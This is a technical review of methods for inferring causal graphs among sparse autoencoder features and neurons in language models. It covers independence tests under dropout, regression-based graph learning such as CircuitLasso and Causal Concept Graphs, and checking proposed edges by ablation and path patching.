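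Dai, Ng and colleagues (2024) show in *Gene Regulatory Network Inference in the Presence of Dropouts* that ignoring dropouts tends to make the graph too dense, because conditioning on a gene controls for it only partly when some of its non-zero values are recorded as zero. For each test, they therefore leave out all samples in which any variable in the conditioning set is zero. The remaining values of those variables are the true ones, so conditioning on them works as intended. Zeros in the two variables being tested don't require leaving out a sample.

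Deletion removes the false partial correlation of 0.21 in the earlier example, where the table contained only R = max(0, Z). At 300 prompts it leaves about 150 for the test, but at lower firing rates little remains:

| Firing rate of the conditioning features | One feature in the set | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 | 75 | 38 |
| 30% | 90 | 27 | 8 |
| 10% | 30 | 3 | 0.3 |
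| 5% | 15 | 0.8 | 0.04 |

These counts assume that the conditioning features fire independently. With 27 prompts left, a Fisher z test conditioning on two features keeps an edge only if the partial correlation is at least 0.50 in magnitude. PC removes an edge whenever a test fails to reject independence, so deleting prompts can make it remove most true edges in later rounds.

The method also rests on assumptions about how the zeros arise, and these hold for some SAEs but not others:

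- **Zeroing must not affect the underlying variables.** This holds for SAE features, because the network does not read the SAE's output. In a ReLU MLP, later layers do read the clipped value of a neuron, so for influence that passes through the neuron a zero is the true value and deleting it only wastes data.
- **Whether a variable is zeroed must depend only on its own value.** ReLU and JumpReLU features meet this condition, since each has a fixed threshold. In a top-k SAE, a feature can become zero because other features are stronger.
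- **Any dependence must show among the non-zero values.** This fails if Y depends on a feature in the conditioning set only through whether it fires, or if the dependence appears only when that feature is off.

Without the second assumption, Dai and colleagues delete samples with a zero in any variable in the test, including X and Y. A missing edge then still means that neither variable directly influences the other, but an edge may reflect one variable's effect on whether the other is zeroed. This approach only partly helps with top-k SAEs, because most competing features are usually outside the table and so act as hidden common causes of the zeros.

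Dai and colleagues tested deletion on ten simulated and curated gene datasets, each with 5,000 cells and a 50% dropout rate, using nine algorithms including PC. Deletion recovered the graph's edges more accurately than leaving the data untreated in 64 of the 90 combinations of dataset and algorithm. Filling in the zeros with estimates was worse than leaving the data untreated in 45 combinations, and converting the data to on–off values was worse in 58. They also ran PC on 21 genes in 9,843 real cells. With deletion, most edges matched known relations, but without it, many did not. These results favour deletion when samples are plentiful, but a table with 300 prompts is a much harder case.

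Another approach estimates the correlations between the hidden values. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization*, prove that if X, Y and Z are jointly Gaussian and mutually dependent, and X and Y are independent given Z, then X and Y are dependent given any version of Z cut into categories. In the example above, recording only whether R is positive would raise the false partial correlation from 0.21 to 0.27.

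The independence test DCT assumes that each recorded variable comes from applying fixed thresholds to a hidden Gaussian variable. The firing rates then determine the thresholds, and the share of samples in which two features fire together determines the hidden correlation. Suppose two features each fire on 30 of 300 prompts and fire together on 10. The thresholds are 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, and firing together on 3.3% of prompts corresponds to a hidden correlation of about 0.51, whereas the on–off values have a correlation of only 0.26. DCT uses regression to infer conditional independence from the estimated correlations, and it computes p-values with a large-sample normal approximation. The correlation estimate is imprecise when the features fire together on few samples. In this example, its standard error is about 0.17 even if we know the firing rates exactly.

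DCT splits every variable into two levels, which discards information when the variable has more. In *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025) use all cells of the table and weight them to make the estimate as precise as possible. They report that the advantage is largest in small samples. This gains nothing for two on–off features, because the four cells provide three independent equations for three unknowns (two thresholds and the correlation). It could help for features recorded at three or more levels, such as off, weak and strong.

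For a ReLU or JumpReLU feature, the hidden variable would be w · h + b, the value before the SAE applies its threshold. These values are jointly Gaussian if the residual stream is, and Haider and colleagues found that its dimensions are close to Gaussian within one kind of text. But SAE training favours directions whose values are usually small and occasionally large, so SAE features are probably less Gaussian than most directions. Top-k features do not fit the model because they have no fixed threshold.

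Unlike geneticists, interpretability researchers can usually record the hidden value itself, so these methods are most useful when only the thresholded activations are available.

### Comparisons at small samples

No benchmark has established which test works best on activations. In a survey published in August 2026, Averin and colleagues rank families of tests by their known properties, without running experiments, and list a systematic comparison as an open problem. They rate partial correlation as suitable for small to medium samples and regression tests for medium ones. Contingency-table and kernel tests need medium to large samples, while nearest-neighbour and machine-learning tests, including the GCM, need large ones. For non-Gaussian continuous data, they recommend regression tests or the GCM when computing power is limited. With more computing power, they suggest nearest-neighbour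 tests for small conditioning sets and RCoT for large ones, and exact KCI only when computation is not a constraint. With a few hundred prompts, KCI's computing needs are a weaker reason to avoid it than these recommendations suggest.

Shah and Peters compared several tests at 50 to 400 samples, on five kinds of simulated data with curved relations or noise whose size varied. The GCM, with boosted regression trees, stayed close to the intended 5% error rate once there were enough samples to learn the curves. The other tests had more trouble with false positives. When X had a weak direct effect on Y, all methods except the residual prediction test detected it increasingly well as samples were added. However, with 100 datasets per setting, the comparison could clearly show a fault only when a test's error rate was 11% or more. The simulations also included no variables that were mostly zero.

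In *Quantum-enhanced causal discovery for a small number of samples*, Terada, Arai and colleagues (2025) claim gains at the small sample sizes that matter for feature tables. They run PC with KCI but calculate similarities with simulated quantum circuits instead of a Gaussian kernel. In their first experiment, on graphs with three variables, the quantum kernel did better at small sample sizes for colliders and forks, with no clear difference for chains and unrelated variables. Quantum circuits also generated the source variables, which may have favoured a quantum kernel.

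Their second experiment used ordinary data, mainly linear relations between Gaussian variables. With default settings, the quantum kernel failed on colliders. They then shuffled the data to make the variables independent and chose the kernel setting that minimized the test statistic on the shuffled data, which reduces false positives. After this tuning, the quantum kernel beat a Gaussian kernel with a standard width at small sample sizes, including 50. They also applied the quantum kernel to 50 of 394 Boston house price records and to data from 100 of 299 heart patients. In both subsets, it recovered relations that the Gaussian kernel found only in the full data.

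Terada and colleagues tuned only the quantum kernel, so their comparison does not show that quantum circuits caused the gain. They acknowledge that tuning should in principle improve any kernel. The comparison also left out the Fisher z test, which suits linear Gaussian data. The more useful result for feature tables is the tuning procedure, which researchers can apply to a Gaussian kernel on an ordinary computer.

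### Choosing a test

The table below shows which tests suit which features when there are 50 to 500 independent prompts. The cut-offs are rules of thumb based on the calculations above, and a researcher can check them by running PC on simulated data with the same firing rates as the real data.

| Features | Samples | Defensible test | Main assumption or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions, or SAE values before thresholding | 50–200 | Rank PC | An increasing function of each feature is Gaussian |
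| The same, with curved relations | 200–500 | GCM with a flexible regression, or KCI with a tuned width | The regression can learn how each feature depends on the conditioning set |
| Gated neurons | 200–500 | GCM that also tests products of features | The researcher chooses the products in advance |
| ReLU or JumpReLU features that fire on at least 30% of prompts | 200–500 | GCM, without prompts on which a conditioning feature is zero | At most two conditioning features |
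| SAE features that fire less often, but on at least 10 prompts | 50–500 | Exact test without conditioning, then Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel | Ignores activation size and hidden values; at most two conditioning features |
| SAE features that fire on fewer than 10 prompts | 50–500 | Exact test without conditioning, or leave them out | Finds only very strong positive relations |
| Any features, given a topic or template | 50–500 | Shuffling within groups | Several independent prompts in each group |

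## Graphs learned from model features so far

No published study appears to have run PC or FCI on SAE features or neurons. Mechanistic Validity comes closest, with an outline for a PC script that has not been written. The script would connect attention heads and MLP layers using 40 prompts and a significance level of 0.01. With 40 prompts, two components would need a sample correlation above 0.40 to keep their edge in round 0. The outline also specifies testing each pair given all subsets of the other components, which is how SGS works, the exhaustive method that PC improved on.

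*Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov, 2023) applies constraint-based algorithms to a transformer, using partial correlations from its deepest attention layer. However, the nodes in each graph are the tokens of a single input, not model features.

Other researchers have built feature graphs without independence tests. *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (2018) compressed an image network's activations into features, took the graph's arrows from the network's architecture, and left learning the structure from data to future work. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) connected features in neighbouring layers using similarity measures such as Pearson correlation. It also compared the correlations with the effects of setting the earlier feature to zero in the network,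 and found them only weakly related.

Four newer methods estimate each feature's dependence on several others at once, instead of measuring similarity between pairs. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* describes one, and another is CircuitLasso, a sparse regression by Yin and colleagues. *Preliminary Results on Building Graphs from SAEs*, a LessWrong post, runs a separate regression for every feature in a layer. In *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2025) learn the features and the arrows between them at the same time.

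| Method | Model | Features | Samples | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Concept Graphs | GPT-2 Medium, layer 12 | 64 | 300 prompts | directed |
| CircuitLasso | GPT-2 small, 12 layers | 32,768 per layer | 8,551 sentences | directed by layer order |
| Regression within a layer | Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | about 131,000 | 200 per feature | undirected |
| Temporal model | Pythia-160m, one layer | 3,072 | 50 million tokens | directed |

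### Learning the directions from the data

*Causal Concept Graphs* predicts each feature as a weighted sum of the others. Let C be the table of activations, with 300 rows and 64 columns, and let W_ij be the weight of the arrow from feature i to feature j. The method chooses W to minimise

‖C − CW‖² + λ₁‖W‖₁ + λ₂h(W),  where h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − 64

The first term penalises prediction errors, and the second penalises large weights, which pushes many of them close to zero. The third penalises loops. W∘W is W with every entry squared, so positive and negative weights cannot cancel. The exponential of a matrix is a sum of its powers, and the diagonal of the k-th power adds up all routes that leave a feature and return to it after k arrows. If the graph has no loops, only the zeroth power contributes to the trace, and it contributes 64, so h(W) is zero.

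The penalty turns a search over graphs into ordinary numerical minimisation. Xun Zheng and colleagues introduced it in 2018 in a method called NOTEARS, and Mechanistic Validity gives the same formula. *Causal Concept Graphs* calls it the DAGMA penalty, but DAGMA, which Kevin Bello and colleagues published in 2022, replaces the exponential with a logarithm of a determinant:

−log det(sI − W∘W) + p log s

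where s is a positive constant. This is also zero for a graph without loops, and it makes the minimisation easier numerically.

NOTEARS requires h(W) to be zero, while *Causal Concept Graphs* adds it to the objective with a fixed weight of 0.05. In the finished graphs, h(W) is between 0.0005 and 0.0006, which the paper treats as zero. But two features joined by arrows in both directions, each with a weight of 0.1, add only 0.0001 to h(W). A graph with a value of 0.0005 could therefore contain about five such pairs, or many more loops with smaller weights. The paper's score counts every arrow with a weight above 0.01, so it would include the arrows in these pairs.

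The arrows have a more basic problem, which is that the squared error depends on the features' units. Take two correlated features A and B, and ignore the sparsity penalty. If the arrow goes from A to B, nothing predicts A, so the total error is

Var(A) + (1 − ρ²) Var(B)

For the opposite arrow, A and B change places. The total for A → B is smaller whenever B has the larger variance, so the method always draws the arrow from the feature with less variance to the feature with more. Suppose X influences Y, with Y = X + U, where X and U each have variance 1. The error is 2 for X → Y and 2.5 for Y → X, so the method gets the direction right. If we record X in units half as large, its variance becomes 4. The errors become 5 and 4, and the method reverses the arrow although nothing in the network has changed.

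Alexander Reisach, Christof Seiler and Sebastian Weichwald showed in 2021 that NOTEARS and similar methods can do well on simulated data because variance there tends to increase along the arrows, and that sorting the variables by variance often does as well. An SAE feature's variance depends on how often and how strongly it fires. *Causal Concept Graphs* states its objective for activations on their original scale, so an arrow between two of its features may show only which one fires more often or more strongly. Dividing each feature's activations by their standard deviation would remove this bias, but the two possible directions between a pair of features would then fit equally well.

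The graph has more samples than features, but the average SAE feature fires on only about 15 of the 300 prompts, and even the 64 most active features can fire on at most 61 prompts on average. The paper also trained its SAEs on the same 300 examples, with a penalty on the covariance between features. This penalty reduces the dependence that the graph is supposed to find.

### A score that never uses the network

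To test its graphs, *Causal Concept Graphs* calculates a Causal Fidelity Score. It picks 20 features with many outgoing arrows, "ablates" each one, and compares the effect with that of ablating a random feature. The effect of feature i is

Δᵢ = average over j in Dᵢ of ‖[CW]ⱼ with cᵢ = 0 − [CW]ⱼ‖₁

where Dᵢ contains the features that i points to with a weight above 0.01, and cᵢ is the column of i's activations. The matrix CW holds the predictions of the fitted linear model. Column j of CW is a sum with one term per feature, and the term for feature i is cᵢW_ij. Setting cᵢ to zero removes exactly this term, so

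Δᵢ = ‖cᵢ‖₁ · (average weight of i's outgoing arrows)

The formula calculates effects using only the activation table and the learned weights, without running GPT-2 with a feature switched off. If the graph contains a false arrow, the formula still counts its weight as an effect.

The score is the average over 20 pairs of

min(Δ_central / max(Δ_random, 0.001), 10)

and comes to 5.65, against 1.03 for features chosen at random. Ranking features by the size of their activations gives 2.48, and ranking them by variance gives 3.38. The paper takes the gap as evidence that the graph identifies features with large causal effects.

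Much of the gap could come from features without outgoing arrows. Their Δ is zero, so the denominator falls to 0.001 and the ratio usually reaches the cap of 10. The paper acknowledges that this happens often. Suppose half of the random features had no outgoing arrows and the other half had the same effect as the central ones. The score would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, close to the published value, even though the central features would be no more influential than any other feature with outgoing arrows. Under the same assumptions, randomly chosen features would score 2.75 in place of the central ones, so 1 is not a natural chance level for this formula either.

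The paper describes its score as a lower bound because the cap limits the ratios. Removing the cap could only raise the score, but the ratios would then depend mainly on the choice of 0.001 as the smallest denominator. A more informative comparison would be with a graph fitted to activations shuffled separately within each column. That graph would also have some features with many outgoing arrows and others with none, so it could score well above 1.

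The score also doesn't show whether the loop penalty helps to find the true order. It drops to 4.2 without the penalty, which the paper interprets as evidence that the penalty gives a more plausible causal ordering. The drop shows only that the penalty changes the weights from which the score is calculated. The reported p-values, below 0.0001, have the same limitation because they concern differences in this score. They are based on 15 runs, which reuse three datasets with five random seeds each.

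### Lasso regression with a known order

Yin and colleagues avoid the problem of variances by taking the order from the network. CircuitLasso minimises

‖H − AᵀH‖² + λ‖A‖₁

where H has a row for each recorded variable and a column for each prompt, and A_ij is the weight of the arrow from i to j. Up to this point the objective resembles that of *Causal Concept Graphs*. But CircuitLasso allows only weights that follow the layer order, so loops are impossible and the problem splits into a separate regression for each variable on those before it.

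Each of these regressions is a lasso, a linear regression that penalizes the absolute size of its coefficients. With a single predictor, and with predictor and target both scaled to variance 1, the lasso shrinks the correlation r towards zero by an amount set by the penalty strength λ, and returns exactly zero if |r| is smaller than that amount. With many predictors, it can set most of their coefficients to zero. The lasso can therefore select a small set of predictors even when there are more predictors than samples, in which case ordinary regression has no unique solution.

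Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann used the lasso to learn undirected graphs in 2006, a method they called neighbourhood selection. They regress each variable on all the others and connect it to those with non-zero coefficients. For Gaussian data, this estimates which pairs of variables have a non-zero partial correlation given all the others. We cannot calculate those partial correlations directly when variables outnumber samples.

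The lasso finds the right predictors only under conditions of its own:

- **Few true predictors.** With independent Gaussian predictors and k true ones among p, the lasso needs roughly 2k · ln p samples. For 32,768 features, 8,551 samples allow about 410 true predictors per feature, and 300 samples allow about 14.
- **Coefficients that stand out.** A coefficient smaller than the shrinkage disappears.
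- **Limited correlation between true and false predictors.** The technical name is the irrepresentable condition.

The third condition is the hardest to accept for SAE features. Let Y = A + B + U, where A and B are independent with variance 1, and let N be a feature that has a correlation of 0.6 with each but no influence on Y. For instance, A and B could respond to two kinds of food and N to food in general. The lasso shrinks the coefficients of A and B, leaving part of their influence unexplained. N correlates with both unexplained parts, and because 0.6 + 0.6 is more than 1, the lasso can reduce its objective by giving N a non-zero coefficient. This happens at any positive λ, however many samples we collect. If λ shrinks as samples are added, the coefficient of N also shrinks, but the false edge can remain.

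When several features are near-copies of each other, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the others, and a slightly different sample can change which one it keeps. PC may instead delete the edges to all of them. But the lasso never tests two features without conditioning on others, so it can find direct influences that PC loses in round 0 when two routes nearly cancel.

### How many edges CircuitLasso finds

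Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on InterpBench, a set of 86 transformers that Rohan Gupta and colleagues published in 2024. Most of the transformers were trained to carry out a chosen algorithm, and all have known circuits, so researchers can count false and missed edges. Yin and colleagues used the 16 main synthetic cases and one natural-language task, indirect object identification (IOI). In IOI, a model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Mary".

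The comparison methods approximate interventions. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate how the output would change if one edge carried the value it has on an altered prompt. EAP-ig improves this estimate by averaging gradients over several steps between the original and the altered prompt.

Over all 17 tasks, CircuitLasso averaged 3.16 errors, compared with 2.98 for EAP-ig and 3.61 for EAP. CircuitLasso took 16 seconds per task, while EAP-ig took 49 and EAP took 34. Yin and colleagues describe this as greater efficiency at equal accuracy, but say they are not claiming statistical equivalence.

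An error count is hard to interpret without knowing how many edges the circuits have. The 16 synthetic circuits have 53 edges in total, an average of 3.31 each, so a method that always returned an empty graph would average 3.31 errors per case. The next table compares this baseline with the three methods on the same cases. Recall is the share of true edges that a method finds, averaged over cases.

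| Method | False edges | Missed edges | Total errors | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty graph | 0 | 3.31 | 3.31 | 0 |
| EAP | 0.85 | 2.23 | 3.08 | 0.30 |
| CircuitLasso | 0.44 | 1.90 | 2.34 | 0.40 |
| EAP-ig | 0.54 | 1.65 | 2.19 | 0.49 |

CircuitLasso therefore improves on an empty graph by about one edge per case. It makes fewer errors than the empty graph in 11 of the 16 cases, but it finds no true edge in four. EAP-ig misses every true edge in only one case. Nine of the circuits have two edges, and CircuitLasso finds one of the two in seven of those circuits.

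The averages over 17 tasks also imply about 16 errors on IOI for both CircuitLasso and EAP-ig, and about 12 for EAP. So EAP, the simplest of the three methods, did best on the only task with natural text, although a single task is weak evidence.

These results are better evidence about graphs learned from recordings than the score of *Causal Concept Graphs* is, because the true circuits are known. But the nodes are model components such as attention heads, which are far fewer than SAE features. CircuitLasso also had better data than ordinary recordings would provide. It used both the original prompts and the altered ones that EAP needs, and the alterations vary exactly the part of the input that matters for the task.

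A version of CircuitLasso with nonlinear regressions made 2.84 errors on average, slightly fewer than EAP-ig, but took 3.7 times as long as the linear version. The improvement is small, so nonlinearity is probably not the main reason for the missed edges on these tasks.

### CircuitLasso on SAE features

For SAE features, Yin and colleagues recorded GPT-2 small on 8,551 sentences from CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical examples from linguistics publications. With Z_l for the table of features after layer l, they fitted

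‖Z_{l+1} − AᵀZ_l‖² + λ‖A‖₁

for each pair of consecutive layers. Every regression has 32,768 predictors, almost four for each sentence. It is reasonable to use only the layer immediately before, because everything that earlier layers contribute has to pass through the residual stream at that point. But the SAE omits part of the stream, and the averages over tokens omit more.

Averaging over tokens also makes sentence length a common cause of the features' averages, as it does for features with extreme values at the first token. One feature in layer 12 fires on words that end in "-self". Its value is about 1.53 on both "himself" in "Kiss himself" and "itself" in "This list includes my name on itself". Averaging over five tokens in the first sentence and nine in the second reduces these values to 0.31 and 0.17.

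Yin and colleagues traced edges back from the features that matter most for predicting whether a sentence is grammatical. Some of the resulting paths follow one concept through the network. For example, one path runs from a "-self" feature in layer 8 through similar features in layers 9, 10 and 11 to the one in layer 12. These features may largely be near-copies of one another.

Other edges are harder to explain as influence. CircuitLasso draws an arrow from a hunger and thirst feature in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. Yin and colleagues call this edge spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentence. In one of the sentences, "He said that himself was hungry", the "-self" feature fires on "himself", which comes before "hungry". A transformer like GPT-2 cannot pass information back to an earlier token, so in this sentence, at least, a response to "hungry"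 cannot have caused the response to "himself". Yin and colleagues could have ruled out such an edge by using a separate column for each token position.

They also found an arrow from eating in layer 8 to hunger in layer 9, which they say appears to run the wrong way, and another from hunger in layer 9 to eating in layer 10, which they describe as a cause and its effect. But the layer order fixed both directions before they ran the regression, so neither arrow is evidence about which concept causes the other.

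The final regression, from the features in layer 12 to the grammaticality label, shows how easily a model with more features than samples can overfit. At the chosen penalty, it classified 95.7% of the training sentences correctly but only 72.8% of the test sentences. With a penalty so strong that hardly any feature had a noticeable weight, test accuracy was still 69.1%. The 32,768 features added less than four percentage points, and this gain is slightly overstated because the chosen penalty was the one with the best test accuracy. The chosen model was also not very sparse, since about 4,600 features had coefficients above 0.41.

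Yin and colleagues checked their circuits in the network using two measures from Marks and colleagues. Faithfulness is close to 1 if the circuit's features largely reproduce the model's output when all other features are removed. Completeness is close to 0 if removing the circuit leaves little of the behaviour. On both measures, CircuitLasso scored close to a method that selects features by intervention. This supports its choice of features, but ablating a feature removes all its connections at once, so the result does not test individual edges.

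They tested edges separately by setting individual coefficients to zero and recalculating the output from the fitted regressions. They found that a small set of edges accounts for most of the predicted behaviour. Like the ablations in *Causal Concept Graphs*, this test uses only the linear model, so it cannot show whether an edge exists in the network.

CircuitLasso also helped remove gender bias from a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. On Gemma 2 9B, selecting features took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for the intervention-based method, and the retrained classifier reached 96.9% accuracy instead of 96.0%. This is a practical success for sparse regression, but the experiment used features from one layer and no edges between them.

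### Undirected graphs within a layer

*Preliminary Results on Building Graphs from SAEs* makes a more modest claim. It draws undirected edges between features in one layer, where no feature can influence another during a forward pass, and interprets them as dependence. Its method is neighbourhood selection with some extra steps:

1. Calculate the correlations between features on random web text, apply a Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff, and keep only the strongest candidates for each feature.
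2. Run a lasso regression for each feature on its candidates, and keep an edge only if both features select each other.
3. Repeat this on 30 random samples of text, and each time also run it on a copy of the data with the values of every feature shuffled.
4. Keep edges that recur more often in the real data than in the shuffled data.

Much like round 0 of PC, the first step excludes uncorrelated pairs that become dependent only after conditioning, such as the two parents of a collider. Neighbourhood selection would otherwise connect these pairs.

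On Gemma 2 27B, repetition separated the real data from the shuffled data very clearly:

| Samples in which an edge appears | Edges in the real data | Edges expected by chance | Estimated share due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 30 | 204,609 | 196,273 | 96% |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 | 3.5% |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 | 0.35% |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 | 0% |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 | 0% |

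The full counts imply that a single sample gave at least 12,000 edges on average, of which about 6,600 could have come from chance. Requiring an edge to appear twice removes most of the chance edges, since chance correlations rarely recur in new text. Stability selection uses the same idea but draws its subsamples from one table. Fresh text is better, and it is easy to get when studying ordinary web text, but it may be impossible to get for a rare behaviour with a few hundred prompts.

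As with any shuffling check, these estimates leave out false edges due to hidden common causes. The post also used only one shuffled copy per sample, so the zeros in the lower rows are less certain than they look.

The 302 edges found in all 30 samples connect 227 features. The largest group has 98 features, and its subgroups have mixed themes. Smaller groups are easier to interpret and include possessive pronouns, forms of "to be" and negations. Many of the smallest groups consist of near-copies with similar directions. But across the stable edges, an edge's strength was only weakly related to the similarity of its two features' directions, so most of the graph could not have been inferred from the SAE's weights.

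*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* uses a very similar method to describe how features depend on each other in a given dataset. It reports sparse, stable and modular graphs on web text and on WMDP-bio, a collection about hazardous biology.

### Directions from non-Gaussian noise

A researcher who wants arrows within a layer, or between features whose order is unknown, needs information beyond conditional independence. LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model), which Shohei Shimizu and colleagues introduced in 2006, obtains it from the shape of the noise. Suppose that X influences Y through

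Y = X + U

where X and U are independent and each is either 1 or −1 with equal probability. If we regress Y on X, the residual is U, which is independent of X. If we regress X on Y, the slope is ½ and the residual is (X − U)/2. When Y is 2 or −2, X and U are equal and the residual is zero. When Y is 0, they differ and the residual is 1 or −1. The residual is uncorrelated with Y but clearly depends on it, so only X → Y fits the data with independent noise. If X and U were Gaussian, the residuals would be independent in both directions and the method could not choose.

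SAE features are far from Gaussian, which suits LiNGAM, but the method also requires linear relations, independent noise and no hidden common causes. None of these holds for features, as the discussion of PC's assumptions showed. Clipping alone can make the residual depend on the predictor even when the regression follows the true causal direction. According to a University of Edinburgh lecture on causal discovery, such methods are also harder to apply to discrete data, which would include features recorded as on or off.

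The original LiNGAM also needs more samples than variables. Samuel Wang and Mathias Drton published a high-dimensional version in 2020 that finds the causal order by comparing higher moments (averages of products such as X³Y). They proved that it recovers the graph even if the number of variables grows faster than the number of samples, as long as each variable has few parents. Their theory assumes noise with a log-concave density, which has a single peak and no heavy tails. A feature that fires on three of 300 prompts does not fit this assumption well, because those three prompts determine nearly all of its higher moments.

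Song and colleagues build non-Gaussian noise into a model of how features depend on each other across a text. Let x_t be a layer's activation vector at token t and z_t the list of features. They assume

x_t = A z_t

z_t = B₁z_{t−1} + … + B_L z_{t−L} + M z_t + ε_t

where A converts features into activations, the B matrices describe dependence on features at earlier tokens, M describes dependence within a token, and ε_t is independent noise. Training fits all of these together by reconstructing x_t while penalising large noise values and large entries in B and M. The features and the graph therefore come from one model, whereas the other methods start with a finished SAE.

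The features and arrows are provably unique, up to specified changes such as reordering and rescaling, if at most one noise term is Gaussian and several other conditions hold. One of these conditions is that there are no more features than entries in x_t. In Pythia-160m, x_t has 768 entries, but most of the published examples use 3,072 features, so the proof does not cover them. A version trained with 768 features does meet this condition.

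In simulations with up to 1,024 variables and 50 million samples, Song and colleagues recovered the true features with a correlation of about 0.9. On real text, they used 50 million tokens and looked back up to 20 tokens. Their model connects a feature for "appeals" to a later one for "affirmed" in legal documents, and nationality adjectives to the nouns that follow them. These connections are convincing as regularities of English text, but they cannot be direct influences in the network, because the connected features are in the same layer and the text is fixed.

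They compared their method with an ordinary SAE followed by regression, scoring each by the coefficient of the expected relation divided by the standard deviation of all coefficients. Their method scored 19.95 on legal text, against 0.54 for the ordinary SAE, and 2.66 on emails, against 0.74. Part of this advantage could come from the sparsity penalty, which pushes most coefficients to zero. This reduces the standard deviation and so raises the score of any remaining coefficient.

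*Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) introduces CREATOR, a method that also learns features and arrows together, but uses differences between datasets instead of between tokens. It was tested on the last hidden states of several language models processing news stories, fairy tales and plain texts. CREATOR recovered the expected arrows among three story features better than an earlier method, but the paper calls for broader evaluation before recommending it. Arranging three features chosen to match the parts of a story is also much easier than arranging thousands with no known order.

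A causal graph over features can be reproduced only if the features themselves can be. In *Understanding Language Models 2*, a later essay on his work, Song argues that researchers should check whether features are stable across training runs before looking for causal structure among them. *Causal Concept Graphs* reports that its score varies little over five random seeds, but two graphs can have similar scores without sharing any edges. A stricter check would be to train a second SAE on the same activations, match its features to the first SAE's by direction, learn a graph over the matched features, and count how many edges reappear.

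## Checking a proposed edge by intervening on the network

If an edge from feature A to feature B is correct, changing A inside the network should change B. Researchers who learn feature graphs have rarely tested this. *Causal Concept Graphs* and CircuitLasso's edge test both calculated effects from a fitted linear model instead.

### Ablation and patching

To ablate a feature during a forward pass, the researcher sets its activation to zero, or to its average over the prompts, and lets the later layers compute as usual. To change an SAE feature's activation by δ, the researcher adds δ·d_A to the residual stream, where d_A is the feature's decoder direction. This leaves the SAE's reconstruction error unchanged.

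Activation patching sets a feature to the value it takes on another prompt. Marks and colleagues define the effect on an output measure m as

effect = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

where "do" marks an intervention. For example, x_clean is "The teacher", a_patch is the feature's value on "The teachers", and m is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". If patching raises m, the model uses the feature to choose the verb.

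The gradient approximation replaces the edited run with a slope:

effect ≈ (∂m/∂a) · (a_patch − a_clean)

One backward pass gives this slope for every feature at once. The approximation fails when the slope changes between the two values. Suppose B = max(0, A − 1) and we raise A from 0.5 to 3. B rises from 0 to 2, but the slope at 0.5 is zero, so the approximation predicts no change. Marks and colleagues use a more accurate version that averages the slope over ten points between the two values. Here eight of the ten slopes are 1 and the other two are 0, so the average is 0.8 and the predicted change is 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, which is correct.

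### Direct and total effects

If we change A and let everything after it respond, the change in B is the total effect, which includes influence that passes through other features in the graph. The direct effect is the change in B when we change A but hold those other features at their original values.

An edge in a DAG claims a direct effect. A total effect shows only that some route of arrows leads from A to B. The two can differ greatly, as in the earlier example of near-cancellation, where raising A by one unit raises C by 0.14 in total but lowers it by 0.5 if we hold B fixed. The difference is the indirect effect through B. (*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) calculates indirect effects on a model's output by the same subtraction.) A researcher who measured only the total effect might reject the true edge from A to C. In a chain A →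 B → C the opposite happens, because the total effect would seem to confirm a false edge:

| How A and C are related | Total effect of A on C | Direct effect, with B held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A influences C only through B | yes | no |
| A and C only share a common cause | no | no |
| A influences C directly | usually | yes |
| A's direct and indirect influence nearly cancel | almost none | yes |

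The yeast knockouts described earlier measured total effects.

Path patching is the standard way to isolate a direct effect in a transformer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends it for finding which components interact, since ordinary patching doesn't distinguish direct connections from mediated ones. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes four forward passes. The first two record the activations on prompts x and x′. The third runs x′ with the sending component set to its value on x and the other later components held fixed, and records what the receiving component computes. The fourth puts this new value into an otherwise normal run on x′ to see how the output changes. To test an edge between two features, we only need the receiver's new value, so we can skip the fourth pass. If we ablate the sender, we don't need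 a second prompt either.

When we test an edge from A to B in a DAG over recorded features, we should hold only the other recorded features fixed, because the edge may include influence through unrecorded features. If we also froze every attention and MLP output between A and B, A could reach B only by remaining in the residual stream, and the test would only measure overlap between the SAEs' weights, as it does for two features in the same layer. To hold a recorded feature fixed at a later layer, we calculate its new activation and add enough of its decoder direction to restore the old one. Changes that leave the feature below its threshold still get through, because its activation stays at zero.

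A direct effect can also depend on the values we hold the other features at. For example, a gate has no effect on its neuron's activation when the factor it multiplies is zero. So finding no effect on one prompt doesn't refute an edge.

### How many forward passes the tests need

The earlier estimate of about 100 million passes for 1,000 features and 200 prompts assumed a separate pass for every pair, but far fewer are enough. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which traced how GPT-2 small performs the indirect object identification (IOI) task described earlier, one pass changes a single attention head and freezes the others at their original activations. The pass saves what each receiving component computes before overwriting it with the frozen value. The same method works for features. If we change A and hold all other recorded features fixed, a single pass gives A's direct effect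 on every later feature.

The next table is for a network with ten layers of 100 features each and a graph with 300 edges that start at 150 different features. Each method also needs 200 unedited passes.

| What the researcher tests | Passes per prompt | Passes for 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair in different layers, one at a time | 450,000 | 90 million |
| The 300 proposed edges, one at a time | 300 | 60,000 |
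| Every feature in the first nine layers, reading all later features | 900 | 180,000 |
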